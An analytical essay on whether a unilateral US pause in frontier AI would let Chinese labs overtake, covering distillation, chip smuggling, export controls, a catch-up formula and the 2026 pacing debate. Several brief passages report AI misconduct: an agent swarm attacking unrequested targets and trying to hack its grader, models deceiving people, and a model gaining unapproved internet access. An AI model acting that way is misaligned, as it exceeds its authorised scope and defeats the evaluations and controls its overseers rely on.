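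People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. AsiaOne quotes a US official as saying that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's commerce ministry, which is no more neutral than Anthropic, rejected the American charges as groundless in September and said that developers everywhere distil, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

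### Smuggled chips, rented chips and theft

Chinese laboratories also have more American chips than the export rules were meant to allow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch used two methods. The first started with indictments and press reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each was likely to sell, giving about 700,000.

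The plausible range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, but trade data also suggest large-scale smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling on this scale matters a great deal to Chinese laboratories, but according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, it is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with American companies.

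A Chinese company can also avoid smuggling by renting chips in another country. Export law long covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres on chips they could not legally import. Other Chinese companies bought chips for use abroad. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites a single anonymous industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked entities outside China. This figure is separate from Epoch's smuggling estimate, which covers only chips inside China.

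Theft could erase a lead faster than any other way of catching up, because a thief who copied a model's weights (its trained parameters) would have the whole model at once. Parrack cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND and warns that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state. Although this shows that theft is possible, it is not evidence that China has already stolen a frontier model.

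### Controls on chips and on outputs

Washington has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. In May the bureau took a stricter line with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which clarified that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need a licence.

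In November the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for chips going to foreign data centres that supply significant amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies there if the exporter reports the sale. It took effect on November 19, and companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain licences, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). It is too early to tell how much the rule will slow Chinese training.

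Enforcement also depends on diplomacy. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing. Prosecutors are investigating the Singapore company over Nvidia chips.

AI companies are making most of the effort to prevent distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation histories, a technique that can expose a model's reasoning. Several US agencies issued a joint warning in September, but by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation.

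These defences may be working. One person familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that better safeguards had helped to delay GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, as The Business Times reported. This is some of the best evidence that distillation matters to a leading Chinese laboratory, because restricting it seems to have slowed the company's work. Yet Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, in the same month. The company built it on an existing model of 750 billion parameters and says that a new design makes it as good as models three or four times the size. If so, Z.ai's own research has made up for some of what it lost from distillation.

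Critics of export controls expect this response in hardware too. They argue that China would have kept buying American chips if it could, and that the controls gave Huawei a captive market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60 per cent in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Beijing also seems to want Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. When Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, China imposed its own restrictions on importing it.

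Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips years before the export controls, and that there is little evidence of China catching up. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it also expects Nvidia to widen its lead in compute per unit of memory, and Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The controls may therefore be speeding up the Chinese chip industry while leaving Chinese laboratories short of compute for the rest of the decade. Faster growth in Chinese chipmaking would matter less in a six-month halt than in a ten-year one.

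### What an American halt would cut off

A halt by American developers would affect these channels differently from tighter controls:

| Source of Chinese progress | If American developers halted | If Washington tightened controls |
|---|---|---|
| China's own research | Continues | Slows, because experiments need chips |
| Copied American methods | Fade as laboratories use up what is known | Change little |
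| Distillation | Continues, up to the level of existing American models | Slows if safeguards hold |
| Smuggled and rented chips | Continue, and may become cheaper | Become scarcer if enforcement works |
| Chinese-made chips | Continue | May improve faster, as critics expect |
| Theft of models | Yields nothing newer than the last American model | Depends on the laboratories' own security |

If American laboratories halted development, their existing models would stay in use, so Chinese laboratories could keep distilling them and using them as programming and research assistants. With this help they could probably reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, but they would then need their own ideas and experiments to go further. Epoch similarly says that copying and distillation mainly help a laboratory short of compute to catch up, and that only faster innovation gives it a chance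 to overtake.

A training halt does nothing to stop China from getting American chips. If American companies stopped training larger models and did not use the spare capacity to serve customers, rented compute might get cheaper. Without export controls, a unilateral halt could then give Chinese laboratories more computing power, which is the input they lack most.

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from each channel. Anthropic thinks closing off both illicit chips and distillation might produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months, which implies that these two channels account for at least half of the reason China is so close. The company has long supported export controls and would profit from weaker Chinese competition, so its estimate may be high. The rough calculation from compute alone gives a similar range, but it assumes a growth rate and can't confirm Anthropic's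 figure.

### Does Beijing want the frontier?

Even if Chinese laboratories could overtake the United States after it halted development, they or their government might prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Alexander divides the AI race into compute, models and applications. According to one common account, China is pursuing a "fast follow" strategy, in which it lets American companies pay for the expensive discoveries, copies them within months, and tries to win in applications, where its manufacturing industry is an advantage.

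Some evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories have reasons to follow American ones rather than try to lead. Documents reviewed by Reuters show Beijing encouraging distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, and the government's AI+ programme promotes AI use throughout the economy. Chinese companies also have less to spend on experiments that may fail. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch suggests that Chinese and American laboratories may have different goals.

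If that is right, a US halt would leave China with no one to follow, and its laboratories would have to fund discoveries that they used to get cheaply. They might advance slowly, or turn to making existing models cheaper and more widely used. Anthropic warns that wide use could itself give China an advantage over a country with somewhat better models, but American companies could also keep deploying AI during a halt.

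The fast-follow account is weaker as a prediction of what China would do if it were in the lead. With a ninth of the leader's compute, China has good reason to follow whatever its ambitions are, so we can't tell from its behaviour so far whether its government doesn't want to lead or lacks the means. Anthropic believes that Beijing is determined to become the leading AI power, and Epoch sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that Beijing is becoming more interested in general, human-level AI. An American halt would also make it easier for China to take the lead, since Chinese developers would only need to pass a fixed target instead of one that moved ahead every few months.

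## How long would an American lead last if the United States stopped?

If Chinese laboratories are six months behind and keep up their speed, the simplest estimate is that the American lead would last six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that an American pause "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company catches up. If the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

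Chinese laboratories get part of their progress from American methods and model outputs, so they would probably slow down if American laboratories stopped. The simple answer assumes they would keep their speed. The more they borrow, the longer the lead should last.

### A follower that slows down as it catches up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned this idea into a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). The model has a leader and a follower, separated by a capability gap *G*. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its capability each month. Diffusion, Gan's word for what the follower learns from the leader, closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap each month. The follower's capability therefore grows by *a* + *δG* each month.

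When the leader halts, the gap starts to shrink, and diffusion shrinks with it because there is less left to learn. If *δ* is 10 per cent, diffusion closes 10 points of a 100-point gap in a month but only 2 points of a 20-point gap. Own research does not fade in this way. If the gap is *G*₀ at the moment of the halt, then after *t* months it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

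*T*\* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *u*), where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.

The ratio *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. Diffusion supplies a share *u*/(1 + *u*) of the follower's progress, which is half when *u* is 1.

To compare the catch-up time with the lag, Gan supposes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. The lag is then *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months, and

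*T*\*/lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

This ratio approaches 1 as *u* approaches zero, so the simple answer is right only for a follower that borrows nothing. Any other follower takes longer than the lag to catch up.

If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2 and *u* is about 3.9, so the follower borrows roughly 80 per cent of its progress from the leader. Diffusion closes about 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The table shows how the gap would close after a halt.

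| Months after the halt | Gap left, simple answer | Gap left, Gan's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 59% |
| 6 | 0% | 31% |
| 9 | – | 12% |
| 12 | – | 0% |

If the gap were half as large when the leader stopped, with *a* and *δ* unchanged, the follower would catch up in about eight months. With a quarter of the original gap, it would take about five months, and at true parity it would take no time. Catch-up time falls more slowly than the gap because the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself.

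Those figures hold the follower's own research constant, but a gap may have narrowed because that research improved. Suppose the Chinese lag fell from six months to three. If it fell only because a Chinese company had just released a model and its American rivals had not, the catch-up time would be the eight months already given. If Chinese laboratories had permanently halved the lag by copying faster, the catch-up time would be six months. If they had halved it through better research of their own, the catch-up time would be less than four months, under half as long as in the first case.

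### Where the 12 months come from

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption in Gan's model, not a result. Both it and the lag come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the American lead at four to eight months. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because so much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms.

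Gan says that these are illustrative scenario inputs and that nobody has measured the diffusion share. Gan calculated the 80 per cent figure from an assumed catch-up time of one year, so it can't be evidence that China would need a year. The figure is also sensitive to the lag. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the follower borrows 94 per cent of its progress with a four-month lag and 58 per cent with an eight-month lag.

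Gan's fuller version of the model starts at a future point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. In it, compute doubles every six months and better models speed up research. To fit the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, the follower's own research has to run at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at equal capability. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would be enough for that pace. As a rough check, China has about 11 per cent of America's compute, which by the same rule should give it about a third of the American pace.

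Gan also calculated catch-up times for stronger followers, keeping the lag at six months:

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's pace | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | 6.0 months |
| 100% | 4.4 months |

The last figure is shorter than the lag because the follower would have more chips than the leader had when it did the same work. A follower working at a third of the leader's pace would need eight or nine months. Comparing leading companies instead of countries gives an American compute advantage of about 3.5 to one and a catch-up time of about seven months. The lead would therefore probably last less than a year, unless Chinese laboratories get much less research out of each chip than American ones.

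Gan's division between *a* and *δ* differs from the division between China's homegrown progress and what it derives from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer count smuggled chips, purchased training environments and the help Chinese researchers get from American models among China's US-derived capabilities. Smuggled chips and existing models would remain available after an American halt, so in Gan's formula they belong with China's own research, which does not fade. China could therefore depend heavily on American technology and still catch up quickly.

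Washington could try to lengthen the catch-up time by reducing diffusion or slowing the follower's own research. In the worked example, a 10 per cent cut in either adds only about 0.6 months. In the fuller model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

Those gains are small because the cuts to diffusion come when the leader halts. If Washington halved diffusion while American developers were still going at full speed, the gap would eventually double by the simple formula, and a halt could then last 24 months instead of 12. Half of that growth would take about ten months. A country that wants the option of stopping alone has good reason to secure its laboratories first. Lifland and colleagues suggest slowing down and rapidly improving security at the same time, because American companies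 cannot yet protect their models from a foreign state. They think this might even leave the United States with a larger lead once AI becomes superhuman.

### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader slows to a speed *v* instead of halting, the gap changes by *v* − *a* − *δG* each month. It settles where those terms balance, at

*G*\* = (*v* − *a*)/*δ*.

The overtaking threshold is therefore *v* = *a*. A leader keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If it moves more slowly and both keep going at those speeds, the follower eventually overtakes it. In the worked example, the threshold is a fifth of full speed.

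If Chinese developers keep their old pace and the Americans go at half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year. In Gan's model the lead never runs out, because the Chinese slow down too, and the gap settles at 37 per cent of its original size. But if the leader later had to stop completely, the earlier slowdown would mean the follower caught up in just under seven months instead of 12.

In the fuller model, the leader at full speed spends half its compute on capability research. Gan finds that spending 0.85 per cent would be enough to stay ahead until AI surpasses human scientists in every field, although getting there would take 47 months instead of 18. If the leader spends 0.5 per cent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

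These thresholds are low because Gan's follower does little research of its own. To match a rival's own research at equal capability, a leader needs to spend about as much compute on research as the rival does. If China has a ninth of America's compute and spends half of it on research, the American threshold is nearly 6 per cent. With the 3.5-to-one ratio between leading companies, the threshold is about 14 per cent.

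That is close to a limit the AI Futures Project has proposed. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capability research at 15 per cent of companies' compute, and want independent auditors to check how they use it. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would add about a year before the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI improving itself. By the company comparison, American developers under this cap would stay barely ahead of a China that did not slow down, and would have almost no time to respond if something went wrong.

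### Is compute the real lead?

Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, argues that the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, and that a lead of a few months in models is the wrong thing to protect. As AI does more AI research, a country with more chips can run more automated researchers and experiments at once.

Research speed rises more slowly than compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to the square root of 3.5 (1.87), so it implies nearly the same diminishing returns that Gan assumes. An American laboratory that had used up its lead could match its Chinese rival's research speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety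 and security. It could also use twice as much compute for research as the rival and pull ahead again.

Parrack adds that slowing down may delay progress less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. Haste can therefore cause delays, but one company's troubles aren't enough evidence that a slower pace would cause none.

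One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that this is a danger because the compute in a single project is what counts, and both countries divide theirs among many companies. It gives Google about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. China as a whole has about 10 per cent by Epoch AI's estimate, so a single national project could match or exceed OpenAI and come fairly close to Google. Parrack thinks that if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier laboratory could match it with a small fraction of its own. That looks optimistic given these shares, at least for OpenAI, which might need half of its compute or more. But Chinese companies have not yet pooled their chips, and a merger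 on that scale would be hard to hide.

Export controls might also fail during a slowdown. A slowdown does not itself weaken the controls, and Huawei makes too few chips to close the gap soon. But American policy is less dependable than China's chip shortage. Washington relaxed its rules on Nvidia's H200 chip in January, and a slowdown of several years would give it many more chances to relax the controls again. If it did, the compute argument would be much weaker.

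Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident, but its advantage in compute would help protect it. An American laboratory that was three months behind but working 1.9 times as fast would draw level in a little over three months. Parrack points out that even if the two countries then stayed level, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China, enough for several defenders against every Chinese attacker. The advantage could be even greater. If China has one unit of compute and spends half of it on research, and the United States matches that research out of its nine units, the United States has 8.5 units left for other work and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one.

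This insurance works only if the United States notices in time. It also protects less if better models greatly speed up research, because a Chinese laboratory with the better model might then work as fast as its larger American rival. Superior numbers help most when the two countries' models are about equally good, since nine weaker defenders may not stop one stronger attacker.

Parrack defends pacing, not a halt, for example through a cap on the compute that companies spend on research. An American laboratory that trains no new models gets no research speed from its extra chips, so it could not stay above the overtaking threshold no matter how many it had.

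Spare compute would still make restarting easier. Lifland and colleagues say that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Gan calculated an extreme case in which the leader halts for three years while the follower carries on. The follower overtakes, but the leader restarts with many more chips and becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 40. This result depends on the follower's own research running at 13 per cent of the leader's pace, so it probably makes a long halt look safer than it is.

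### How soon is "soon" at today's gap?

The latest estimates of the Chinese lag range from three to nine months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) noted that the same model scores 162 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first exceeded that score exactly six months before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates the lag at six to nine months.

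The gap in scores has widened since October. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and that no Chinese model is in the top ten. Part of the change comes from a revision of the index in late October, when Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished tests. 祁 also says that American companies are trying to stop their capabilities from spreading, which forces Chinese laboratories to rely more on their own methods. In Gan's terms, *δ* is falling, and *a* may rise in response.

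The formula converts each lag into a catch-up time once one knows how much of its progress the follower makes by itself:

| Share of Chinese progress from own research | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 33% | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 100% | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |

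The second premise of the parity argument is that China would soon overtake the United States if the United States stopped alone. In every case in the table, China would at least catch up during a halt of 18 months or more. The table does not support the premise for a halt of a few weeks, since the shortest catch-up time is about three months. Abu Baker argues that American companies could slow down for about a month without risking the lead. For halts of between three and 18 months, the outcome is uncertain because it depends on the size of the lag and on how much of China's progress comes from its own research, which nobody has measured. If the lag is six months and China's own research supplies a third to a half of its progress, China would take eight to ten months to catch up.

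Chinese laboratories would also need longer to build a commanding lead than to catch up, because once they drew level they would have no American advances left to borrow. If their own research had supplied half of their earlier progress, they would need another year to get as far ahead as the Americans are now with a six-month lead, and if it had supplied a fifth, they would need two and a half years. American developers could restart at any point in that time. These figures assume steady research speeds, however, and a country whose AI had begun to improve itself could pull away much faster.

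The premise is therefore true only of a long unilateral halt, though with real parity it would be true almost from the first day. Lifland and colleagues favour slowing down at home even if China does not follow, but they think this can gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

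## Did the argument against stopping change when Chinese models caught up?

Opponents of a halt cited China well before Chinese models came close to American ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April, witnesses told a Senate subcommittee that a pause would favour China. OpenAI had only just released GPT-4, and no Chinese company had a comparable model.

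The China objection was weaker in 2023 than it is now. If the American lead was a year or more, a six-month pause would have shortened it but not ended it, even if Chinese laboratories had kept working at full speed. The letter also called on every laboratory to stop, not just the American ones. Critics raised the objection before Chinese models caught up, but with parity they can argue that even a six-month pause would put China ahead if its laboratories kept working.

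### After DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

Two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger warned in The Wall Street Journal that China was trying to catch up. Their article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), called for strong export controls and a more active effort to develop AI. Three days after R1 came out, before it had caused much alarm in Washington, President Trump ordered a plan to sustain American dominance in AI. He later described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry.

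Amodei thought many Americans had misread R1. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he said people new to the subject had seen a cheap Chinese model but missed the long-running fall in costs behind it. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic that December, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic thus treated R1 mainly as a reason to tighten chip controls. Few people in Washington were proposing a halt in 2025, so there was little reason to use the parity argument against one.

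The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 caused more alarm about the gap itself. Yet later that month, employees of the AI companies that K3 threatened most published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for a way to slow down just when China seemed closest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, counts 1,134 signatures, slightly fewer than Fortune does.

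Some people in the industry still supported slowing down when the gap was small, but this doesn't show that parity was their reason. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the same month are a more obvious one.

### September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down, neither of which had to do with China. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

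He also explained why he had thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, and he thinks an extra year or two to study it could greatly reduce the danger. By his account, a pause became valuable only after the United States' long lead had shrunk to a short one.

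Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

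Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and that it should not cost the United States its lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises his limit as allowing democracies to slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because slowing more could let those projects pull ahead. Amodei said he agreed with Bessent about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead.

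The size of the lead therefore determines how much slowing Amodei's rule allows. He later wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Giving up that entire lead would provide between a quarter and all of the year or two he wants. Any more time would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China. This helps explain why he also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry objected to that request, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

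His main competitors backed the call. Altman wrote the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters. OpenAI's chief scientist had said a few days earlier that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, well enough to keep scaling up at full speed.

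Trump refused the next day. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He said some guardrails were possible but gave no details. Johnson said on CNN that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", as reported in NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He also used competition with China to argue against a much milder measure than a halt, saying the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session.

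Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, Bessent told an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that "nothing else would matter" if China were to pull away in AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

None of these statements depends on parity. Trump and Johnson talked about keeping a lead, and Bessent warned about what would happen if China got ahead. A politician could have made the same arguments in 2023, and could still make them if the gap grew to two years.

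Trump also denied that the danger was real. On September 14 he called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference. Huang also considers the risks overblown, though a slowdown would reduce demand for the chips his company sells. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to slow down even without a rival, so Chinese progress can't be the whole explanation for Trump's refusal.

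David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave a different answer. He told the companies to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected that they wanted protection from lawsuits and from newer competitors. Those motives may well have played a part, but Amodei's argument for coordination does not depend on them, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its American rivals within weeks, whatever China does.

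One objection from that week did depend on Chinese progress. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argued that China was already winning in open-weight models, because users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy thought inspections and release tests would prevent American companies from competing for those users. Few people could have made this argument in 2023. But downloads measure popularity rather than capability, and a halt to training would not stop American companies from publishing the models they already have.

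By October Bessent was more conciliatory. In *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, Stan (2026) reported that he still criticised "alarmism" and said the laboratories must take responsibility for their risks, but also said Washington would propose a system for China and the United States to warn each other of AI incidents. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reported that he considered more cooperation with China desirable. The change came about three weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released and well before the gap widened in November, so a growing American lead can't explain it.

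### Amodei's November essay

On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first is about China, so he would still have two reasons to continue if Beijing agreed to stop. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible, and he did not make that conditional on China stopping too.

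The essay does not distinguish between a unilateral and a mutual pause, which is hard to reconcile with his statement to Reuters in December that a global pause was very unlikely but worth attempting. Perhaps he opposes a pause as US policy now but would accept one that China could be held to, a possibility that is lost if only the November sentence is quoted.

His proposals for legislation include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. They also include a power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. His most specific proposal for slowing development is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help develop later ones.

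Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much delay the rule would cause. If it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive three and a half to five months later. These are median results from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. They also assume a broader rule than Amodei's, which would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Even so, the delay is shorter than the six to 12 month lead Amodei describes, which makes the proposal consistent with his September rule.

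The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei deals with the China objection only briefly. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He backs three bills on chip controls to slow China. Like Parrack, he does not ask the United States to accept falling behind.

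### What has anyone actually stopped?

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Anthropic has not said that it is withholding a finished model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports a delay until at least January.

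Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks it matters less because Anthropic's other research continues. His model estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. He expects a longer delay from another of Anthropic's commitments, a trial waiting period of 14 days before it uses a new model for AI research. He estimates that if Anthropic kept the waiting period, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks.

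OpenAI has stopped work more abruptly. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model learns by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

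The US government banned Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. Garekar explains that the government used export controls because the United States has no law specific to AI safety. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

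| 2026 | Who decided | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US government | Public use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 18 days |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

None of the four stops was a national halt. When one company stops, the others carry on, so the country keeps most of its lead even if the company loses its own. The June ban affected customers but not training. All four stops were also much shorter than three months, the shortest estimate of how long a Chinese laboratory would need to catch up. They show that competition with China does not prevent a brief stop, but not how Washington would react to one long enough to endanger the lead.

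OpenAI's pauses also came during the lull in Chinese flagship releases between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. An 11-day stop would probably have been harder to defend if a Chinese company had taken the lead during it.

### Use, persuasion and feasibility

Politicians may be using the China argument more often since Chinese models caught up. In 2023 it came from witnesses at a subcommittee hearing, whereas in one week of September 2026 the president, the speaker of the House and the treasury secretary all made it. But by then AI had become an election issue, and calls to slow down had become more frequent and prominent, which gave opponents more occasions to repeat their best-known objection. Without a count of speeches over several years, nobody can separate the effect of parity from the effect of increased debate.

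Many people in the industry accept the argument that the United States should not stop for long while China continues, but they still want to slow down. Bauschard criticises the idea of an AI race but agrees that the country cannot simply stop alone. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, has called for "mutual slowing" with China. In Congress, the leading House Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries, called for decisive action to slow development, while Johnson used China to argue against hasty regulation. They were looking at the same gap between American and Chinese models, so their disagreement must come from something else, such as how dangerous they think AI is.

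Amodei is the clearest case of someone who changed position. He was worried about China before R1 and still was after Kimi K3, but in between he went from seeing little use in slowing down to campaigning for it. The advance of Chinese models limited what he was prepared to propose, but it did not prevent this change.

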